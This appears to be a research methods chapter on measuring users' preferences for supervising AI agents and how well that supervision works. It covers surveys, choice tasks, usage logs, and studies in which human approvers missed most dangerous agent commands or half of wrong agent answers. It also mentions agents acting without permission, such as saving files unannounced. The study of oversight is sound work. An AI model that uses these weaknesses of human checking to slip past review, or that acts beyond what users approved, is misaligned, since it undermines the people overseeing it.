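Many studies use ratings to measure whether users prefer to run a system supervised or unsupervised. After each task with OpenClaw, each of the 20 students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| Task | Success | Usefulness | Trust | Knew what it would do | Supervision required | Should ask first | Need to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
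| Find a deadline in files | 4.80 | 4.30 | 3.90 | 4.00 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.10 | 3.20 | 2.60 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 4.35 | 3.95 | 3.50 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 4.05 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 4.25 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

The last three columns gave different results, although their questions sound similar. The email task scored at least 1.8 points higher than any other task for wanting the agent to ask first. For supervision required, it scored only 0.25 points above the next task, and neither supervision nor the need to verify differed significantly between tasks. A researcher who had asked only about "supervision" would have missed the study's main finding. Students may have taken that item to mean how closely they had to watch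 the agent work, rather than whether they wanted a veto.

General statements can mislead too. At the end of the session, the students' average agreement that they preferred to approve important actions was 4.60. Yet the submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks, and it was the one in which they had least wanted the agent to ask first.

Pochampally and colleagues use the term *delegation regret* for cases where users accept an agent's result but are dissatisfied that it acted without permission. One student thought it risky to let the agent send an email unchecked, "but it did a good job with the information provided". In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, although the schedule was useful.

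The evidence for regret is suggestive but indirect. None of the seven ratings measured it, so the researchers inferred it from written comments. They had asked students to name the most confusing or risky part of each task, which encourages complaints. A direct question would be better: "If you did this task again, would you let the agent take this action without asking you?" Comparing the answers with the success ratings would show how many users were satisfied with the result but unhappy that the agent hadn't asked first.

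The study has other limits. The participants were computer science students at one university, and the researchers wrote the single-item ratings themselves because they found no existing questionnaire specific enough. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second. The students knew the documents were made up and the email would go to a test account, so they might insist even more on approving an email to a real professor. On the other hand, this version of OpenClaw sent emails without a preview, and the rating of 4.65 is partly a reaction to that design. The ratings differ sharply between tasks for these students and this agent, but they don't show how much users in general want to approve an agent's actions.

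### Rankings: household robots

Ranking options prevents people from rating all of them highly. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to rank four versions of a household robot for tasks of differing risk. One version was fully autonomous, one learned from the user's demonstrations, one was operated remotely by a professional, and one was operated remotely by the user.

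Participants also rated their *sense of agency* with each robot, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. The researchers' statistical model estimated it at 3.4 out of 5 when the user operated the robot, 2.5 when the user had taught it, 1.5 when it was fully autonomous and about 1.4 when a professional operated it. Having a human operator therefore did not by itself make people feel in control. Among participants who trusted the professional operator, the estimate rose from 1.4 to 2.6. Survey designers who offer an option such as "a person supervises the system" should therefore specify who that person is.

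The rankings varied with risk. For watering plants and fetching the mail, participants mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For feeding a dog or playing board games with their ill mother, they most often gave first place to the robot they operated themselves but disagreed about second place. Some chose a professional, whom one participant compared to a pet sitter, while those who mentioned distrusting outsiders chose the robot they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies and fetching medication after surgery, the robot they operated themselves came first and the autonomous one last.

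Yang and colleagues conclude that people can keep much of their sense of agency with an autonomous robot if they program it themselves. This is plausible, but the robot descriptions also differed in other ways. Users could use a controller to take over the robot they had programmed, while the fully autonomous one could start tasks without a command. Participants may have valued being able to intervene more than programming the robot. Where possible, ranked options should differ in only one respect.

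The 21 participants, 18 of them women, were all aged 18 to 34. They had watched a short video and read descriptions instead of using the robots. The researchers left two of the original eight tasks out of the analysis, partly because participants found them confusing, so it is worth testing such scenarios on a few people first.

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. A user may find the top three equally good, or may dislike every option and rank the least bad one first. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also asking, "Which of these would you find acceptable?"

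### Forced choices and choices that take effect

In a forced-choice question, the user picks one option for the next occasion. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) uses this format for an agent that adds a 15-minute review session to a calendar. Participants choose between "Propose it first and wait for me to accept" and "go ahead without asking, then tell me". In a separate item, they judge whether the agent's behaviour was appropriate for the user in the example, which separates their views of someone else's situation from their own preference.

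Forced choices are easy to answer and report ("34 of 50 users chose approval before each payment"). But they don't show how strong the preference is, and participants still give up nothing by choosing approval.

A choice that takes effect removes the second weakness. After the first 30 invoices, the researcher tells users that they will process 30 more and lets them choose whether to approve each decision or let the assistant work without review. Users who choose approval must then approve 30 decisions, and those who choose no review get a smaller bonus if the assistant makes errors. To cover several tasks without running them all, the researcher can ask about each one and then draw one at random to carry out. Even so, losing part of a bonus is a much smaller worry than overpaying a real supplier.

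*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) combines a choice with questions that help explain it. In the experiment, 296 people made decisions about lotteries, and each chose between two AI agents that predicted those decisions. One agent used a prompt the person had written, and the other used the person's earlier decisions. Participants then guessed how many decisions each agent had predicted correctly, earned 25 cents for each correct guess, and explained their choice. Anyone who chose the agent they thought less accurate must have had a reason other than accuracy. The same design would work for a choice between supervised and unsupervised operation.

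### Prices

A price can show how much a preference matters to someone. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether others earned more than $80,000 a year. After 40 paid predictions, those who had seen an AI's suggestions were asked to imagine doing the task again and answer "what percentage of your bonus would you give up to receive its suggestions?"

Unlike a trust rating, the share of a bonus that someone would give up for the AI's suggestions can be too high or too low. Participants were right 78.0% of the time without AI and 82.5% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestions with its confidence. If the bonus is proportional to correct answers, the suggestions account for about 5.5% of the bonus earned with them (4.5 divided by 82.5). Someone who gave up 30% would lose money, though they might think the saved effort was worth it.

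The question was hypothetical, and the answers were noisy. The type of information people received about the AI, their scores and their ages together explained only about 7% of the variation. Hypothetical questions about price can also draw absurd answers. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much they would pay, as a one-time price, for an automated version of each task. The median was $10 and 29% of answers were $0, but one person entered $200,000, which adds about $82 to the average of the 2,429 usable answers. Researchers should report the median and the share of zeros instead of the average.

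In the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method*, the price a user states determines whether they spend real money. Suppose users have a £5 bonus for the next 30 invoices, and the assistant will work without review unless they pay to approve its decisions. Each user states the most they would pay. The software then draws a random price between £0 and £2. If the price is no higher than the user's offer, the user pays it and can approve the decisions. Otherwise, the user pays nothing and the assistant works without review.

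The best strategy is to offer exactly what approval is worth to the user. Suppose it is worth £1. A user who offers only 60p misses a good deal if the price is 80p, and one who offers £1.50 overpays by 30p if the price is £1.30. A lower offer never lowers the price, because the software draws the price independently of the offer.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses this method to sell access to an AI tool for tasks with a 50-cent reward. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses a similar method to sell weekly subscriptions to AI assistants, and first checks that participants can work out what two invented bidders would pay. This check matters because people who misunderstand the rules may try to bargain. Participants must also believe the payment is real. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) had people bid up to $15 for their preferred AI model, but warns that the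 bids are best treated as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

Some users would pay to avoid checking, and the invoice question above would record them all as offering £0. Researchers should therefore ask which way of working the user prefers before asking what they would pay for it. For most studies, a forced choice is enough, provided the system then runs the way the user chose. Asking for a price takes more explanation, but it is worthwhile when an organisation has to decide whether supervision justifies the staff time.

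### Why people ask for supervision

Two users may choose to approve each payment for different reasons. One may expect the assistant to make many mistakes, while the other may think it is nearly perfect but want to check because they are responsible for any error. Better accuracy might change the first user's choice but not the second's.

One common reason users want to approve an action is that it can't be undone. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners deciding what to permit cared about whether the action could be undone, whether it matched their request, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. Users may also be more concerned when other people can see the action, as may have happened with the OpenClaw email.

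In a study of 20 professionals, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), one participant would not completely hand over a poorly defined task if they had to "present the result to leadership and be responsible for it", because they would not understand what the AI had done. Another found it hard to understand and fix code that an AI had produced all at once. These participants wanted to stay involved so that they could explain and repair the work, which matters even if the first version is correct.

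People may also enjoy doing a task themselves. Wheeler and colleagues found that people wanted less automation if they worried that it would make life less exciting or fulfilling, but the link was weak. A one-point increase in this worry was associated with a 0.08-point drop in desired automation, while a one-point increase in trust was associated with a 0.47-point rise. Some people also want control for its own sake, which may be why students in the experiments behind the 2001 framework preferred rewards to depend on their own decisions.

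Combining these reasons in one score hides the differences between them. Ma and colleagues note that a worker may think an agent is very accurate but not want to delegate a task because it is personally meaningful. Yet their questionnaire averages two items about trust with two about comfort in delegating, so this worker would get a middling score.

A list of reasons to tick is more informative, but it needs careful design. Wheeler and colleagues' list included serious consequences, the personal nature of a task and enjoyment. It also included "I would want more human judgment or oversight", which restates the preference without explaining it. They showed the list only to people who wanted the AI to do little or nothing, so they did not collect reasons from those who wanted the AI to do most of the work and ask for approval. Researchers should ask everyone who chooses any form of supervision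 why they chose it.

People may also not know which reason determined their choice, so it helps to change one feature of the situation and ask again. *DelegationBench* compares pairs of scenarios that differ in this way, such as whether an agent moves a file to the trash or deletes it permanently. The items below do the same for users who chose to approve each invoice payment. Items that start with "Which option" repeat the five ways of working.

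| Reason | Follow-up item |
|---|---|
| Expected errors | "Out of the next 100 payments, how many do you think the assistant would get wrong?" |
| Irreversibility | "Which option would you choose if you could cancel any payment within 30 days at no cost?" |
| Visibility to others | "Which option would you choose if no supplier or colleague would ever see a mistake?" |
| Responsibility | "Which option would you choose if your manager had agreed to answer for any mistake?" |
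| Enjoyment | "If the assistant did all of this work, how much would you miss doing it?" |
| Control | "Which option would you choose if the assistant made no mistakes at all?" |

Only the answer about expected errors can be compared with measured reliability. If a user expects 10 wrong payments in 100 and the assistant makes 2, the user may accept less supervision after seeing its record. A user who would want to approve every payment even if the assistant made no mistakes has a reason other than expected errors, and the record is unlikely to change their mind. Some of these other reasons rest on facts that researchers can check in different ways. For example, a user may not know that the bank already allows cancellations.

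The reasons also overlap. Being able to cancel a payment matters mainly because the assistant might make a mistake, so a user who switches to "no review" in response to the cancellation item may be worried about both errors and irreversibility. The developer still learns from this switch that a cancellation period would help.

Asking every user all six items would be tedious and would make the purpose obvious. A study can first ask everyone the open-ended question "Why did you choose this option?", then ask them for the estimate of errors and give each user two of the other items at random. The wording is new, so researchers should try it on a few people before relying on it.

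## Whether stated preferences match performance and behaviour

Users who say they want to approve every payment themselves might get worse results than if they let the assistant pay. They might also stop reading the payments once there are 40 a day to approve. Researchers can therefore compare a stated preference with the way of working that gives the best results, and with what the user later does.

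### Keeping one's own decisions when the aid is better

The soldier-detection experiments made the first comparison. In the 1999 version, students viewed each slide, decided whether it contained a soldier and rated their confidence before seeing the contrast detector's decision. After 200 slides, Dzindolet and colleagues told some students how many errors they had made and how many the detector had made. The students then chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials.

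Among students who heard that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students chose to ignore an aid that had made half as many errors as they had.

This choice made little difference to the students' pay. If a student had been right on 60% of the slides and the aid on 80%, the student would earn an average of $3 for ten of their own decisions and $4 for ten of the aid's. People might choose differently with more than a dollar at stake. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards would make students more willing to use the aid, but they did not test this. Their framework also implies that high stakes make people put more effort into working by hand.

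When the students explained their choices in writing, 23% in one experiment said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt that their reward ought to depend on their own work, a reason more common among students whose aid was another person's decisions (44%) than among those with the automated aid (17%). In a group told that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% said that switching would not earn them more. That reason makes sense when the aid is no better, but it can't explain the 81%. The researchers themselves suggested the wish for control as an explanation.

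The order of events also mattered. In a related experiment, students saw the aid's decision before making their own. Their error rate, on the researchers' measure, was 27% when the aid was wrong and 13% when it was right. They seem to have followed its mistakes more than they ignored its good advice, though some of the gap could arise if the aid tended to fail on slides that people also found hard. Similar students doing the same task might therefore rely on the aid for individual slides but reject it when asked to choose outright. A researcher who asks only for the outright choice could conclude that users rely on the aid too little when in practice they rely on it too much.

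*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reported three further experiments with nearly 275 students. The students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, but their decisions showed more disuse of the automated aids. The researchers attributed this to the perfect automation schema described earlier, in which high expectations of a machine make its errors stand out. Whatever the cause, a developer who had only the ratings would have predicted the students' behaviour incorrectly.

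Feedback seems to help. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce found in 2000 that students used the better aid more when they learned of its superior performance after each slide, at the end, or both.

### Algorithms that users can adjust slightly

If people avoid a better aid because they want control, they should accept it more readily when they keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants made forecasts for money and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

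The size of the permitted change made little difference. A small adjustment can't correct a badly wrong forecast, so participants probably did not want the ability to adjust forecasts mainly as protection against large errors. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. People who could modify forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more willing to use an algorithm afterwards.

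This suggests an alternative to full approval that takes less effort. A company whose staff insist on approving payments might instead let them change the payment date or set the order in which the assistant works, and then ask again how they prefer to work. However, the result may not apply to every task, because a user can adjust a forecast slightly but can't partly send an email.

### When a checker makes the result more accurate

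Whether users are wrong to want supervision depends partly on whether it works. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest summary of older evidence, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision.

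The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and quality scores, so the researchers expressed each difference relative to how much results typically varied. On this scale, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

The average combines gains and losses. Where people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one experiment illustrate this, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

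| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detect fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Arithmetic shows what this requires. A checker improves a yes-or-no decision whenever they correct one of the system's errors and spoils it whenever they overturn a right answer. With the birds, people may have corrected 20 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred photographs and overturned 3 of its 73 right answers, which gives 90. With the reviews, they may have corrected 8 errors and overturned 12 right answers, which gives 69. (The totals are real, but the splits are invented to match them.)

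It is harder for a checker to improve the output of a better system, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. The table assumes that the checker catches 60% of errors, and shows how many right answers they could wrongly change before the result became worse than the system's own output.

| System accuracy | Errors per 100 outputs | Errors caught | Right answers the checker can afford to overturn |
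|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| 73% | 27 | 16.2 | 16.2 of 73 (22%) |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| 99% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 of 99 (0.6%) |

A person who wrongly overrules 5% of good answers would raise the accuracy of the first three systems but lower that of the fourth. A user who sensibly preferred to supervise last year's version may therefore lower accuracy by supervising this year's, even if they check answers just as well as before.

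It also matters whether the person and the system make different mistakes. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. But the study pooled independent judgements, whereas a user who reads the AI's answer first may come to share its mistakes.

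The meta-analysis covers AI systems that are now out of date, so it is better evidence about past systems than current ones. About 85% of its results concern choices from a fixed set of options. In the roughly 10% that concern creating something, such as text or images, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the gain could be due to chance. The experiments also varied widely, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular product.

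### How well people check agents

Checking an agent's work is harder than checking a label on a photograph, because the agent may have taken dozens of steps and a mistake in one may not show in the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 technology workers each. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and the user can edit its plan, approve its actions or take over.

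In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked on several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right answer. In open-ended work, then, recognising an error does not ensure that the user can correct it, so the table above overstates how well checking works.

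The third study measured checking directly. Participants reviewed finished answers, half of them wrong, from an agent running GPT-5. They used either the original list of the agent's steps or a new display of the task's requirements, the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each. The first two rows below are calculated from averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
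| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People missed almost half the wrong answers with either display, although they knew their job was to look for errors and spent nearly four minutes on each. The new display made them more confident without helping them recognise more errors. With it, they were about as sure when they accepted a wrong answer (4.82) as when they accepted a right one (4.71). A developer who asked users how confident they felt in their checking would therefore have concluded that the new display was a clear success.

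These figures are rough because only 12 people took part, and they probably checked answers more carefully than usual. Many used the browser to do the task themselves, and several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. They also reviewed far more errors than users of a good agent would. Across both displays, they recognised 54% of wrong answers and rejected 4% of right ones. At the same rates, with an agent that was right 95% of the time, they would catch about 3 of the 5 errors in every hundred answers and reject about 4 right answers. Rejecting a right answer may only waste time, but if the user replaces it with a wrong one, supervision lowers accuracy.

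In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which may help explain why people miss errors. Participants recognized wrong answers least often with a flowchart of the process (39%) and most often with a list of requirements and assumptions (65%), though each display came with different tasks.

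Approving actions one at a time may work even less well. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The company's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human approval to the check would have helped little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through.

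Anthropic sells this product and had an interest in the result. Testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a reader can't tell whether people or the automatic check give the better result overall without knowing how often each blocks a safe command. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

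Reviewing a plan before the agent starts may be a better use of attention. Users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Rejecting a plan suggests that the user has read it, though they may simply have wanted something different rather than found a mistake. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised an agent on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared. Participants did not consistently rate any one strategy best.

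Chen and colleagues argue that success depended partly on whether people recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. This may be why how much control users say they want is a weak guide to the best design. Two designs can give users the same power to stop the agent, but one may make it much easier to tell when to stop it.

Most such studies use tasks that researchers have arranged. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for focusing on artificial checking tasks, and instead examines how software developers oversee agents in their own work. To measure how well users check outputs in normal use, researchers can copy one part of Anthropic's method. They can plant a few known errors among ordinary outputs, make sure that approving one does no harm, and count how many of the errors users catch. They should also count the good outputs that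 users reject.

### Saying "never" and then approving

Yan's experiment on permission rules lets us compare what people say with what they do. The participants who wrote rules mostly chose "Ask me first", so they made most decisions when the assistant was about to act. In 56 cases, the assistant asked to do something beyond its task that the participant had said at the start of the session it should never do. Participants approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once.

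Yan compared this group with 34 people who approved or denied every action. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 60% of these seven, and those who had written rules blocked 40%. Despite this difference, both groups reported feeling similarly in control.

Some approvals were reasonable. All 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight agreed to it, and many travellers would be glad of that call. Someone who says "never" to a one-line description may also reasonably change their mind after seeing the details. The experiment can't distinguish these changes of mind from careless approval. A researcher could do so by showing participants both of their decisions afterwards and asking which one they stand by.

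### What usage logs show about experienced users

Logs from real products cover far more people, and the use they record has real consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent from late 2025 to early 2026, when the default setting required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

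Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets the increase as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

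This interpretation is plausible, but others also fit the figures. Users with 750 sessions differ from beginners in more than experience. The analysis included only people who signed up after mid-September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day, and people who disliked the agent had probably left. Heavy users may also do different work. In addition, some interruptions have nothing to do with supervision. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

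Interruptions also don't show how many errors went unnoticed. If an agent makes ten mistakes and experienced users stop it for two, the logs record two interventions but not the other eight mistakes.

Before automatic checks became the default in August 2026, about 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands of the main type, according to later figures from the same company. A quarter of interactive sessions in that period began with the requests switched off.

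The logs and surveys do not establish that users ask for supervision and then abandon it. The logs contain no stated preferences, and the surveys that report a wish for supervision mostly covered other people and other tasks. The OpenClaw students, for instance, wanted to approve an email, while programmers skip approval for commands that they can often reverse. To test whether preferences and behaviour conflict, a company could ask a random sample of users which way of working they prefer for a specific kind of action, then track the same users' settings and approvals for a month. It should also record the default setting, since many people never change it.

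### Choosing a role in chess

A small chess experiment did question and observe the same people. In *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had eight players share each move with an AI. On every turn, the player chose to be either the "brain", who names the type of piece to move, or the "hand", who decides where to move a piece of the type the AI named. Beforehand, players said which role they would prefer with a weaker, roughly equal or stronger partner.

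Seven of the eight players said they would rather be the brain with an equal partner, and the players' stated preferences were evenly split between the roles when the gap was larger. But in the 381 choices the researchers analysed, players chose the hand 192 times and the brain 189 times, and only three players behaved as they had said they would.

The mismatch may be smaller than it looks. The AI played at the same fixed level for everyone, but nobody told the players what it was, so they could not know which of their earlier answers applied. The first question also asked for one role overall, while the game let them choose again on every turn. In interviews, players said they often took the hand when there were many options or they were unsure what to do, and the brain when they wanted to be certain of moving a threatened piece. A player could therefore prefer one role in general and still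 have good reasons to take the other half the time.

Players' moves were slightly worse just after they switched roles, by about a tenth of a pawn's value. Nargund and colleagues think that choosing a role on every turn added mental work. But players also switched more often in critical positions, where good moves are harder to find, so switching may not have made their moves worse. For survey designers, the more useful lesson is again to ask about specific cases, such as one routine invoice and one unusual one.

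### When it is reasonable to prefer supervision anyway

A user may reasonably want to check a system's work even if measurements show that the system makes fewer errors unsupervised than with a person checking it. Average accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors may matter more to the user than others.

In an invented example, the assistant works unchecked and makes ten errors in 1,000 invoice payments. Nine cost £20 each and one costs £20,000. A checker spots the £20,000 error because the amount looks odd, but misses the other nine and wrongly changes 15 good payments at a cost of £20 each.

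| | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 10 | £20,180 |
| Supervised | 24 | £480 |

Supervision more than doubles the number of errors but still saves almost £20,000, minus the cost of the checker's time. A sample of a few hundred payments might easily contain no £20,000 error, so researchers could conclude that supervision was useless even though users were right to fear the rare case. Anthropic's automatic check far outperformed human testers, but the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Small mistakes by agents can also have serious consequences. A primer from the Social Science Research Council points out that agents work fast across many systems, so one mistake can spread through a whole process.

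Supervision doesn't help if the person checking can't recognise a serious error. Users who want to approve each command because one might be disastrous have good reason to want protection, but they get little of it if, late in a session, they catch only 5% of dangerous commands. According to the primer, effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of what it is doing, being able to control it, and stepping in before a small deviation becomes a serious failure. Researchers can check whether users meet these requirements before deciding whether a preference for supervision is sensible.

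Accountability is a reason to supervise even if checking doesn't reduce errors. Researchers could test whether supervision serves that purpose by asking people who approved the payments to explain them a week later, and comparing their answers with those of people who only received a summary. If the approvers can't explain the payments, approving has made them responsible for decisions they don't understand.

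Users can also check outputs to learn how good the system is. A new user has no record of its errors and can build one only by checking. If a user checks 100 outputs thoroughly and finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3%, by the rule of thumb mentioned earlier. If the user would notice only half of all errors, as in the study of web agents, the highest plausible rate is about 6%. Once the record is long enough, the user could switch to checking a random one in ten outputs, which takes a tenth of the time and should eventually reveal a decline.

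Few of these reasons applied to the students in the soldier-detection study. Every error cost the same 50 cents, they already knew how well the aid had done, and they were not accountable to anyone for the result. Their wish for a reward that reflected their own work is still a legitimate preference, and only about a dollar was at stake. It would be harder to defend if the errors harmed someone else, such as a patient whose doctor preferred to work without a more accurate aid.

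## Analysing the answers: a worked example

In this invented example, a company tests three versions of an assistant it is developing to check invoices and decide which to pay. It randomly assigns 120 users to the versions, 40 to each, and every user processes 40 invoices. The versions are right on 24, 30 and 36 of the 40 invoices (60%, 75% and 90%). At the end, users estimate how many of the 40 the assistant got right.

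### Signed error, absolute error and sensitivity

Here are the answers from five users of the 75% version. The *absolute error* is the difference between the estimate and the measured figure, ignoring its sign.

| User | Estimate out of 40 | As a percentage | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 95% | +20 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 26 | 65% | −10 | 10 |
| D | 20 | 50% | −25 | 25 |
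| E | 18 | 45% | −30 | 30 |
| Average | 26.4 | 66% | −9 | 17 |

The average signed error is much smaller than the average absolute error because A's overestimate cancels part of the other users' underestimates. If the company reported only the signed average of −9, it might tell everyone that the assistant is better than they think, which would be bad advice for A. The absolute error alone would hide the fact that most of these users underestimate the assistant. The calibration error that Steyvers and colleagues used also hides whether users guess too high or too low.

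If these five users are typical of their group, the full results might look like this.

| Measured reliability | Average estimate | Average signed error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | −2 | 15 |
| 75% | 66% | −9 | 17 |
| 90% | 73% | −17 | 19 |

Measured reliability rises by 30 points from the worst version to the best, and the average estimate rises by 15. The sensitivity is therefore 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A sensitivity of 1 would mean that the average estimate rises as much as measured reliability, and 0 would mean that it doesn't change.

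A company that tested only the 60% version would conclude that users judge its reliability accurately on average, while one that tested only the 90% version would conclude that they badly underestimate it. Yet users respond to every version in the same way, with an average estimate of about 28 points plus half the measured reliability. The estimate matches the measured reliability at 56%, so users would probably overestimate a version that was right only 40% of the time.

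*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) similarly distinguishes answers that are too high or too low overall from answers that are too extreme or not extreme enough. Its participants' answers were too extreme at first, the opposite of the pattern in this example.

A real experiment shows how much the choice of versions matters. In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019), 30 people inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory using seven warning systems, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. After each glass, participants learned its true condition and updated their estimate of the system's accuracy. After 30 glasses per system, their average estimates ranked the seven systems correctly. The estimates were close for the three best systems but off by more than ten percentage points for the three worst, so an experiment with only the best three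 would have missed those errors.

The versions should also be far enough apart in reliability. According to the review *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, users are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. Even if sensitivity stayed at 0.5, users' estimates for two versions five points apart would differ by only 2.5 points.

Researchers can easily mistake low sensitivity for high sensitivity. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to estimate the accuracy of an AI that assessed skin lesions, with a bonus for the best estimates. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set people saw explained about 7% of the variation in their estimates, but about 33% of the variation in the gap between those estimates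 and the AI's performance, averaged over six measures.

Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed the differences between the sets. But if participants had fully noticed them, their estimates would have varied a lot between sets and their errors very little. The results look more like low sensitivity, where estimates vary too little between sets and errors therefore differ.

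### Intervals, repeated answers and ceilings

The averages in the invented study are uncertain because different users would have given different answers. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around their average, is about 20 points in each group. Dividing it by the square root of the number of users and doubling the result gives a margin of about 6 points. The signed error could therefore plausibly be between −15 and −3 for the 75% version and between −8 and +4 for the 60% version. A similar calculation gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for the sensitivity. These users evidently notice differences between versions, but their answers change too little in response.

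This calculation requires one answer per person. If the company also asked after every ten invoices, it would have 160 answers per version, but still from only 40 people. Treating these as answers from 160 people would wrongly cut the margin to about 3 points. The simplest remedy is to average each user's answers and calculate the margin from the 40 averages. A statistician can instead fit a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some people consistently giving higher numbers than others.

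Lijo simulated studies of time savings with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each, to see how often intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so. Intervals that treated every task as independent contained it 88% of the time. The figure was 91% for a method that resampled whole workers and 95% for one that repeated the analysis leaving out one worker at a time. With 60 workers, the last two methods performed almost equally well, but treating tasks as independent still gave only 89%.

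Cases can be related too. Invoices from one supplier usually share a layout, so an assistant that misreads one may misread them all. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) therefore recommends resampling whole customers, suppliers or templates when calculating intervals for measured reliability.

A *ceiling effect* occurs when a system is so good that the scale has almost no room above the right answer. Users can overestimate a 98% system by at most two percentage points but underestimate it by far more. Careless guesses will then produce a negative average error even if users aren't pessimistic. Sensitivity also looks low if many users answer "40 out of 40" for both a 96% version and a 99% version. Asking about errors instead, using more cases, and including a weaker version in the study all help.

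### Correlations between averages and between users

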